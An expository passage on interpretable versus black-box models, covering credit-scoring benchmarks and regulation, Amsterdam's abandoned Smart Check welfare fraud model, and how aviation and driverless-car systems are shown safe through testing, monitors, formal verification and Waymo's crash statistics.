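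Chen and colleagues tested the model against black boxes with the same ten-part method that the CORELS team used. These results are from their 2021 paper, and every method had the same prepared inputs:

| Model | Correct predictions | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-group additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

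The first three models are too close to rank, since each model's accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one part to another. The team ran the comparison itself, but IBM's account of the contest, *AI Explainability 360* (2021), also reports a best accuracy of around 74%. The conditional mandate would therefore have required an interpretable model here. It might not today, because TabPFN has since beaten older black boxes on most of the loan-default data researchers have tried.

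IBM's team won first place, also with a readable model. It had two rules with three conditions each and was right 72% of the time. When Chen and colleagues tested the same method, it got 71.1% of cases right but had an AUC of only 0.621. That might satisfy a lender that only accepts or refuses applicants, but a lender that charges riskier borrowers more would need a model that ranks them better.

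To choose the winner, FICO gave data scientists the explanations without the predictions, asked them to work out what the model had predicted, and timed them. This resembles the guessing task in the apartment experiments. It fairly tests whether an expert can follow a model, but it doesn't test whether a refused borrower can, or whether loan officers make better decisions with the model.

The ten-group model also has weaknesses as a source of reasons. For one borrower with a predicted risk of 95.2%, the team listed four main factors. One was that her accounts were 48 months old or less on average, which already implies another, that they were 69 months old or less. The outside risk estimate is a bigger problem because it already combines several signs of risk. A borrower could see that a low estimate had counted against her, but she couldn't learn from the model why it was low.

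### What bank regulators expect

Apart from Regulation B, which protects applicants, the United States has rules meant to protect banks from their own models. The three federal banking agencies replaced those rules on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, describes something close to a testing regime. Under this guidance, banks should test a model on cases and periods not used to build it, have independent experts challenge it, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it in use.

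The guidance suggests measures of interpretability, or a comparison with other models, as ways to check a model whose theory is hard to assess, but it doesn't call for interpretable models. The comparison could resemble Rudin's reporting duty, except that the bank would keep the results to itself. The guidance isn't binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, though they can act if poor model management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe. It doesn't cover generative AI. In its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

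As with parole and pneumonia, these tests are missing some outcomes. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If its model wrongly rejects everyone with a short credit history, comparing predictions with outcomes won't reveal the mistake, but someone who could read the model might question the rule. The bank could also find out by lending to a small random sample of people just below the pass mark. It would lose money on some of the loans, but the experiment would be far easier to justify than sending pneumonia patients home.

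### Counterfactual explanations

A lender can also give an applicant a counterfactual explanation, such as how much less debt would have got her the loan. To find one, a program searches for the smallest change to her application that reverses the decision:

choose x′ to minimise d(x, x′), subject to risk(x′) ≤ 10%

Here x is her real application, x′ is an altered version, and d measures the distance between them.

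The lender has run the altered application through the model itself, so the answer is exactly true of the model, unlike a simplified imitation. Rudin's complaint that explanations are unfaithful therefore doesn't apply. Her objection that the lender doesn't know which change would be easiest for the borrower still applies, because somebody has to decide what counts as the smallest change. Suppose the second lender would accept the invented applicant if she owed $6,000 instead of $8,000, or if her accounts were six years old instead of three. If $1,000 of debt and one year each count as one unit of distance, paying down the debt is the smaller change, at two units against three. If a year counts as half a unit, waiting is the smaller change, at one and a half units against two. As Chen and colleagues point out, setting the weights properly would require information about how hard each change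 would be for her.

The lender could list several changes and let her choose, but it could leave out any that revealed a factor it would rather not discuss. A better remedy is to let applicants try out changes themselves. The Duke team put its model on a public website where anyone could enter the 23 facts and see the result. A lender could offer the same kind of calculator for a black box, and the applicant could test any change she liked without understanding the model. However, competitors could use the calculator to copy the model, and applicants couldn't be sure the lender would still be using the same model after they had paid off the debt.

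### A refused phone contract and a trade secret

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The agency told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally, and the information it sent suggested that her credit was very good. When she asked how the score worked, the agency invoked trade secrecy.

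The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how, so that she can contest the decision. The agency must explain even a complex calculation, but it can't do so by sending her a complicated formula or a description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible.

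This is almost the reverse of Idaho's law on pretrial scores, which a company could apparently satisfy by publishing millions of weights. The EU court doesn't require the agency to use a readable model, and suggests that it might be enough to tell the person it scored how far different data would have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation could therefore satisfy European law, despite Rudin's objection. A consultant's approximation might not, at least for people whose results it misdescribes, because it wouldn't explain the procedure the agency actually applied.

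The ruling also requires the agency to show the information to the data protection authority or a court if it thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the woman may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would endanger a trade secret, but the ruling held that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR. If Glenn Rodríguez had had a similar right, a judge could have looked at the COMPAS weights and told him whether the wrong answer mattered, even if the company kept the formula from everyone else.

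This part of the GDPR covers decisions made solely by automated means, but an earlier judgment makes it harder for companies to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

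### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Article 13 requires their developers to make them transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret the output and use it properly. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations, any features that help explain its output and, where relevant, how well it works for particular groups.

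Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Under Article 9, developers must test the system before selling it, using measures and thresholds they have set in advance. The Act doesn't specify the level of accuracy or require anyone to compare a black box with an interpretable model. For credit scoring, developers assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. These requirements are much weaker than those London proposes for medicine, where a model would have to succeed in a prospective trial.

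Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the company that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies even if an employee made the final choice, so it can help people the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover.

None of these articles requires an interpretable model. A lender could use boosted trees if it had good test results and its staff could interpret the output, perhaps with a post-hoc explanation. The Act sets no test of whether explanations are faithful, so a convincing but unfaithful one could go undetected.

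The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

| Law or guidance | Reasons for the person | Readable model | Test results |
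|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Required | Not required | No general duty |
| US bank guidance of 2026 | Not covered | Not required | Expected, but not binding |
| GDPR, after C-203/22 | Required | Not required | Not part of the right to an explanation |
| EU AI Act | Required on request | Not required, but users must be able to interpret the output | Required, at a level the developer must justify |

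A lender in Vienna could therefore keep its black box and comply with European law if it tested the model, told refused applicants truthfully what had counted against them, and let a court examine the calculation in a dispute. A readable scorecard would make the last two duties much easier to meet. That gives lenders a practical reason to choose a scorecard, but it may not outweigh the profit from a black box that predicts defaults slightly better.

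## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2019 to 2023, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city chose an interpretable model, tested it for bias, consulted people on welfare and tried it on real applications. It then abandoned the model, which had done no better than caseworkers and seemed biased. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated what had gone wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of MIT Technology Review's article, covers the wider story.

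When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, which can delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model that would send fewer people to the investigators and be right about a larger share of them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to repay the excess.

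Officials had reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits, and over six years it falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also used an older Fraud Scorecard that counted gender, neighbourhood, education and parenthood as risk factors.

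### Inputs, training data and consultation

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, also lists information on income and housing. The designers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. If an application scored above 0.56, the model marked it for investigation.

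The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its staff had labelled these cases partly by subjective judgement, so a model could match the labels perfectly and still repeat the staff's mistakes. The cases were also unlike ordinary applications. Staff had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

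This difference affects what a score of 0.56 means. Suppose half the training cases deserved investigation and the score was an accurate probability for those cases. A score of 0.56 then means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of new applications deserve investigation, the odds fall to 1.27 × 7/93, which is a chance of about 9%. The city would need a threshold of about 0.93 for a flagged application to have at least an even chance of deserving investigation. These figures are rough, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and some of those people had done nothing wrong.

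In autumn 2021 city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent people on welfare. Its comments led the city to remove age as an input and use fewer inputs overall. But in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to stop, saying that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It also called the algorithm "disproportionate", since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a city web page, credits the council with "valuable input" but omits its call to stop.

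### The first model and the attempt to correct it

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

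"More likely to wrongly flag" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

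Non-Dutch applicants faced a higher risk of a needless investigation than Dutch applicants. But the model was more often wrong when it flagged a Dutch applicant, so someone could also call it biased against the Dutch. People have argued over COMPAS for similar reasons. Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged.

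Equalising that burden can still leave one group flagged more often than the other. If the model wrongly flagged 137 of every 1,000 applicants in each group, and a third of its non-Dutch flags and 39.6% of its Dutch flags were still mistaken, it would flag 411 non-Dutch applicants per thousand and 346 Dutch ones. Even with an interpretable model, someone has to decide whether that difference is fair.

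The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the model's pattern. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, had warned that a model trained on past investigations could learn historical biases. The model may have done so, but it can't simply have copied the caseworkers' mistakes as the city measured them.

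To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training (reweighting). Suppose the training data included 1,000 people with Western nationalities and 1,000 with non-Western ones, and staff had labelled 450 of the first group and 600 of the second as worth investigating. The program could count each of those 600 people as 0.875 of a person, and each of the other 400 non-Western people as about 1.19. With the opposite adjustment to the Western cases, the weighted share labelled as worth investigating would be 52.5% in both groups. An input that only distinguished the two groups would then no longer help the program predict who had been labelled that way. The city had to know people's nationalities to do this, even though it had excluded nationality from the model's inputs.

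After reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of people with Western and non-Western nationalities. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But before reweighting, the model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than people without children. Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting widened this gap, which the city hadn't checked.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned it about unfairness to subgroups. A model might treat migrants fairly as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain areas. Testing can't easily rule this out. Eight yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 256 groups, so even 1,600 applications would average only about six per group.

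### The pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and the applications it flagged were hardly more likely to deserve investigation than those caseworkers flagged. In a reversal of its earlier bias, it was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

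The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it sounds because they may not have screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports says the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. In the city's Algorithm Register entry, an enforcement officer checked the applications that the model had flagged, but the officer already knew the model's answer, so the check wasn't independent. If caseworkers didn't screen the same applications, the city was comparing the model with their record on earlier applicants, who may have been different. The Swedish breast-screening trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning women to the groups it compared.

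Chance might also explain some of the new bias. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, so that women were wrongly flagged about 22% more often. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model had instead wrongly flagged 240 of the men and 293 of the women, the gap would still be about 22%, but chance would be a poor explanation. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show how worried the city should have been. The city would have done better to decide before the pilot how large a gap it would tolerate and how many applications it needed to detect one.

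Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to test and refine it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead, and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

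Stopping was reasonable, because the model had failed to reduce investigations and continuing could have put more people through needless ones. But the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that going back was also a decision, and that it left the caseworkers' biases in place.

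### Whether reading the model helped

Amsterdam's staff could see how each input raised or lowered a score, but they found the first model's bias by counting the people it had wrongly flagged in each group, which they could also have done with a black box. They would have struggled to find the bias by reading the model, because nationality wasn't an input. The model's curves might show that risk rises with the number of past addresses, and a reader might find that reasonable. But she couldn't tell from the curve whether migrants move house more often or whether people who move often really make more mistakes on their forms. The asthma fault was easier to spot because asthma was an input and doctors already knew it was dangerous.

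No one fully explained the pilot's failure either. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, because cases worth investigating were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold. A reader would find this fault by comparing the two groups, not by studying the curves. Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain. The correction might have gone too far, the new applicants might have differed from earlier ones, or the officers checking the flags might have judged men and women differently.

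A readable model could have narrowed these possibilities. In an additive model, the difference between two groups' average scores is the sum of the differences from each part. If women scored 0.30 higher than men on average, and 0.25 of this came from housing, the city would know which input to examine first. It would then need to check whether the same housing facts had really been associated with mistakes in women's applications. Lighthouse Reports doesn't mention anyone trying this, so the case is only weak evidence that readability can't help with such a fault. The city could have used Shapley values to get a similar breakdown from a black box, though the result would have depended on the comparison it chose.

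The city's openness helped outsiders more than the form of the model did. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, and they built an imaginary applicant to see how the model scored her. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing real applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests for city staff to run on the data and received only the totals. They had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, a city could let journalists audit a black box in much the same way, but they could do little with a readable model that its owner kept secret.

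### The objection to using any model

De Zwart thinks the tests and safeguards missed the main problem. He questions whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, which he thinks nobody can predict. This objection fits parole better than welfare applications, because Smart Check estimated whether an application already contained a mistake, which an investigator could then check. He can still object that the city would be searching someone's private life because she resembled other people who had made mistakes.

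In its Algorithm Register entry, the city says that the model only gives advice, and that one employee checks each flag, another investigates, and a third makes the final decision. It also says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and selects applications better than staff do, and so leads to fewer needless investigations. The entry still contained these claims when the city last changed it in September 2025, two years after the pilot contradicted them.

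This reply would have been stronger if the model had worked. The council's figure of 3% covers only fraud, but the city was also looking for honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. A model that found those mistakes with fewer investigations might have been proportionate. The human checks are a weaker defence. They could prevent a wrong refusal of benefits, but an applicant may have been through a home visit before being cleared.

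Some opponents would reject even a model that worked. Amnesty International wants to ban governments from using risk-profiling algorithms, and wants public bodies to stop using them in the meantime, van Trigt (2026) reports on the Dutch news site Binnenlands Bestuur. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and didn't change their basic opposition to it. A readable model could make appeals easier, but these results suggest that many of the people affected would still object to it.

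A Dutch court has stopped one such system, SyRI, which was designed to detect welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that judges in The Hague ruled in 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI didn't strike a fair balance between finding fraud and protecting privacy. The court's grounds were narrower than Amnesty's because they leave open the possibility that a different system could pass, which Amnesty's ban would not.

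If the city gives up models, it still has to decide whom to investigate. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, says the council has always considered the caseworkers' process discriminatory too. The city could choose applications at random, which would give everyone the same chance of being investigated and show how often mistakes occur among people nobody suspected. But if 7% of applications deserve investigation, about 930 of every 1,000 random investigations would find nothing. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant at home, which treated everyone alike but led to even more needless visits.

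Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who worked on the project, now says the city won't use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That would also mean drawing conclusions about people from their records, but a mistake might only mean that someone gets an unnecessary letter.

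## Aircraft collision avoidance and driverless cars

Aviation and driverless cars give engineers the best chance of showing that a system is safe without being able to interpret it, because everyone agrees that something failed when two aircraft collide. In Amsterdam, by contrast, staff decided partly by subjective judgement which applications deserved investigation, so nobody could be sure how often the model was wrong.

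Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, name aircraft collision avoidance, along with advertising software and the sorting of post by postal code, as systems that need no explanation. They think people can do without one if either of two conditions holds:

1. Unacceptable results have no significant consequences.
2. People have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system enough in real use, to trust its decisions even if it isn't perfect.

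Advertising software meets the first condition, because showing someone the wrong advert does little harm. Collision avoidance can meet only the second, and a new system can't meet it when it first enters service.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also distinguish uncertainty from what they call incompleteness. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate by how much. A problem is incomplete when nobody can write down everything that matters, such as every situation in which a driverless car might fail. They say that people can almost never fully test a system that does a complex task, and that explanations can help people notice what the tests left out. By this reasoning, the case for requiring explanations is stronger for a driverless car than for a collision-avoidance system, which deals with a few numbers about two aircraft.

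### How long a test without failures must last

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing on each trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough trials that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing them all:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

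Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100 takes about 300 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million.

Butler and Finelli apply this arithmetic to software for aircraft and nuclear reactors in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Engineers have traditionally wanted the chance of such a system failing on a mission of one to ten hours to be between one in ten million and one in a billion. For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the formula gives three billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and a single failure would invalidate the result.

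Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs whose failure rates had fallen as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the rates would keep falling in the same pattern. On that assumption, just finding the last bug that had to be removed would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years, because the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely.

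Testing is much quicker for a system that rarely has to act. If a program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can test centuries' worth of inputs in an afternoon. But a flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing it at that rate takes at least as long as using it. The testers also have to know the right answer for each input.

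Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that we can scientifically claim only relatively modest reliability for software. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on testing alone, but reading the program doesn't solve it. Butler and Finelli wrote about ordinary code, which programmers can read line by line, and still expected it to contain design errors.

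*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many miles of driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet had one fatal failure along the way, it would need about 435 million miles. Measuring its death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

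Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human rate. Developers can therefore collect useful evidence about injuries before they sell many cars, but not about deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving needs support from other methods. According to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, the methods they suggest include simulators, accelerated tests, mathematical models, staged scenarios and small pilot schemes.

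### Limits, backups and monitors

Engineers can reduce what they have to prove by restricting where a system operates. A company doesn't need evidence about how its driverless taxis handle motorways or snow if they avoid both, but it needs more evidence if it moves them to a snowy city. London's first step restricts medical models in a similar way, by confining each one to a named decision.

Another method is redundancy, which means having a second component to take over when the first fails. It works well against wear, because two pumps seldom wear out at the same time. But software fails because of design mistakes, and two teams writing separate programs may make the same one. Suppose each of two programs fails on one flight in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail together on one flight in 100 million. If the second program also fails in one of every 20 cases where the first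 does, both fail on one flight in 200,000, 500 times as often. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish independence at such low failure rates, because testing for shared failures would take as long as testing the whole system.

A third method, which avoids part of this difficulty, is to pair a complex component with a much simpler monitor. In a car, a neural network might choose the path while a short program brakes whenever the radar detects something within stopping distance. The monitor can be simple enough for engineers to read in full and perhaps prove correct. Suppose tests show that the network makes a dangerous choice in at most one situation in 10,000, and engineers judge that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the monitor has any fault at all. The chance of a dangerous choice that the monitor fails to stop is then at most:

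1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Multiplying the probabilities is easier to justify here than with two complex programs, because the monitor's design either has a fault or doesn't, whatever situation the car meets. But the one-in-1,000 figure is an expert's opinion, and an expert who has misunderstood the danger may be wrong about both components. The monitor may also cause new accidents. If it brakes hard for every plastic bag, other drivers will run into the back of the car.

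This arrangement is a compromise between Rudin and her critics, because the network can stay opaque while people understand the component that limits the damage. A hospital could use the same idea by sending every pneumonia patient with asthma to a doctor, whatever score a black box gave, but only if it already knew about the asthma problem.

Simulation lets developers repeat rare events. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the software can avoid crashes caused by human mistakes, such as speeding. It can't show what new mistakes the software might make, because those mistakes didn't cause any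 of the original crashes.

Developers combine all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a taxi is safe enough to drive in Phoenix without a person at the wheel. Narrower claims support it, for example that the car detects pedestrians at night, that it stops safely if a sensor breaks, and that remote staff can help it when it gets stuck. Each needs its own evidence, and the developers also have to argue that the narrower claims are together enough to establish the top one. A critic can then challenge a particular step instead of arguing about whether the car is safe in general.

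Waymo says that it tests a new version against acceptance criteria to decide whether it is ready, and that its safety case provides for independent analysis of that process. A safety case can include an interpretable component as evidence but doesn't require one. The main weakness of a safety case is that the company usually writes it and chooses the criteria, so a regulator needs enough expertise to find a danger that nobody at the company thought of.

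### Proving something about a network

Engineers can sometimes prove that a network obeys a rule on every possible input, which is stronger evidence than testing. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its prototype used 45 small neural networks, which took in facts such as the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft and scored five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The networks replaced a very large table of advice that engineers had already calculated, so people knew what the networks were supposed to do. Few medical or criminal justice models have such a complete set of correct answers to be checked against.

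*Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of constraints, and applies it to these networks. To prove a rule, engineers use the solver to search for an input that breaks it. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the rule holds. If it finds one, engineers can study it as a counterexample.

An invented network with two units shows how this works. Its only input is the distance d to another aircraft, in kilometres, and it sounds an alarm when its score is above zero:

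a = max(0, 6 − d)

b = max(0, d − 4)

score = a − 2b

Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs its sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the alarm must sound at every distance up to 3 km. At those distances d − 4 is always negative, so b is zero and the score is 6 − d, which is at least 3. The solver has therefore shown that no input breaks the rule, without testing the distances one by one.

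Now suppose the alarm must sound at every distance up to 5 km. Unit b may be zero or positive, so the solver considers both cases. Up to 4 km the score is still 6 − d, which is at least 2. Beyond 4 km it is 14 − 3d, which falls to −1 at 5 km, so the alarm does not sound at that distance. A tester who tried only 1, 2, 3 and 4 km would have missed this failure.

Each extra unit can double the number of cases, so the 300 units in each ACAS Xu network make about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the limited size of the networks people could verify to this exponential growth. Reluplex solves the ordinary sums first and splits a unit into two cases only when it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017) explains that Reluplex can often ignore many of the units this way, as with b up to 3 km in the invented example. Reluplex could therefore handle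 networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could.

The solver proved, for example, that the networks never advise going straight on when another aircraft is approaching from directly ahead within a set range of distances. It found a counterexample to another rule.

Later solvers can handle many thousands of units, but mostly for narrow rules, such as that tiny changes to one photograph never change its label. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, the type usually used for images. The rules themselves are still hard to write for images, because nobody can define "a child about to run into the road" as a constraint on millions of pixels, the way an engineer can define "directly ahead" with a few numbers.

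A proof also covers only the rule that somebody thought to write. With a solver, the pneumonia researchers could have checked whether asthma ever lowered their network's estimate of a patient's risk, but only if they already suspected that it did. A lender could prove that a longer credit history never counts against an applicant, but it would have to define fairness before it could prove that its model was fair.

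### What aviation regulators ask

Since nobody can test aircraft software for a billion hours, aviation authorities regulate how developers produce it. Developers write down what the software must do, show which requirement each piece of code serves, and test it against those requirements. This process is hard to apply to a neural network, because no single weight serves a particular requirement.

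In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to control and document the training data, the training process and the finished model's performance within its stated operating limits. It also asks for explanations suited to the people who use the system or investigate its failures. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, not ones that act entirely on their own. The same year, the US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap that treats models that stop learning before they enter service differently from those that keep learning.

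Collision avoidance doesn't show that testing can replace understanding altogether. Even if engineers can't follow a network's calculation, they understand the physics, know what output they want and control the conditions of use. London's comparison with aspirin fits a driverless car better, since developers judge most of its software by how it performs.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest results, published on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's staff compared its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, excluding motorways and giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The counts include every crash of the given type, regardless of fault.

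| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The figures in the first row imply about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still very large.

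*Do time of day and day of week matter*, an earlier study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covered 127 million miles and also adjusted for when the taxis drove. Taxis work more at night, when human drivers crash more often. The researchers found 82% fewer crashes with an injury (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer with an airbag opening (80% to 93%), and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

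All these figures come from Waymo, but it publishes the data and other researchers can repeat the analysis. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites an outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 68% fewer crashes that people should report to the police. That category includes less serious crashes, so the smaller reduction doesn't contradict Waymo's. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars. Better brakes and airbags therefore can't explain most of the difference.

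Some of the reduction in injuries has other causes. Waymo's staff raised the injury rate for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's cars also often drive with nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury. It can't explain why Waymo's cars injured 93% fewer pedestrians, or why fewer airbags opened.

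The comparison group also includes drunk and distracted drivers. A city deciding whether to admit the taxis may reasonably use that group, since those drivers are on its roads. But a careful, sober driver would want to know how the taxis compare with drivers like her, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage figures to calculate that.

Rear-end crashes fell least, by 48%, and make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Jang's study, which covers several companies, suggests that other drivers cause most rear-end crashes. In the more serious ones, another vehicle hit the driverless car about eight times as often as the driverless car hit another vehicle. Sudden braking by the driverless car might provoke some of these collisions, though Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving when they were hit.

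Waymo says its taxis have not driven far enough for anyone to judge their effect on deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would be only just enough to show that the taxis were no worse than average. The mileage also covers many versions of the software, so the evidence about the latest version is weaker than the total suggests.

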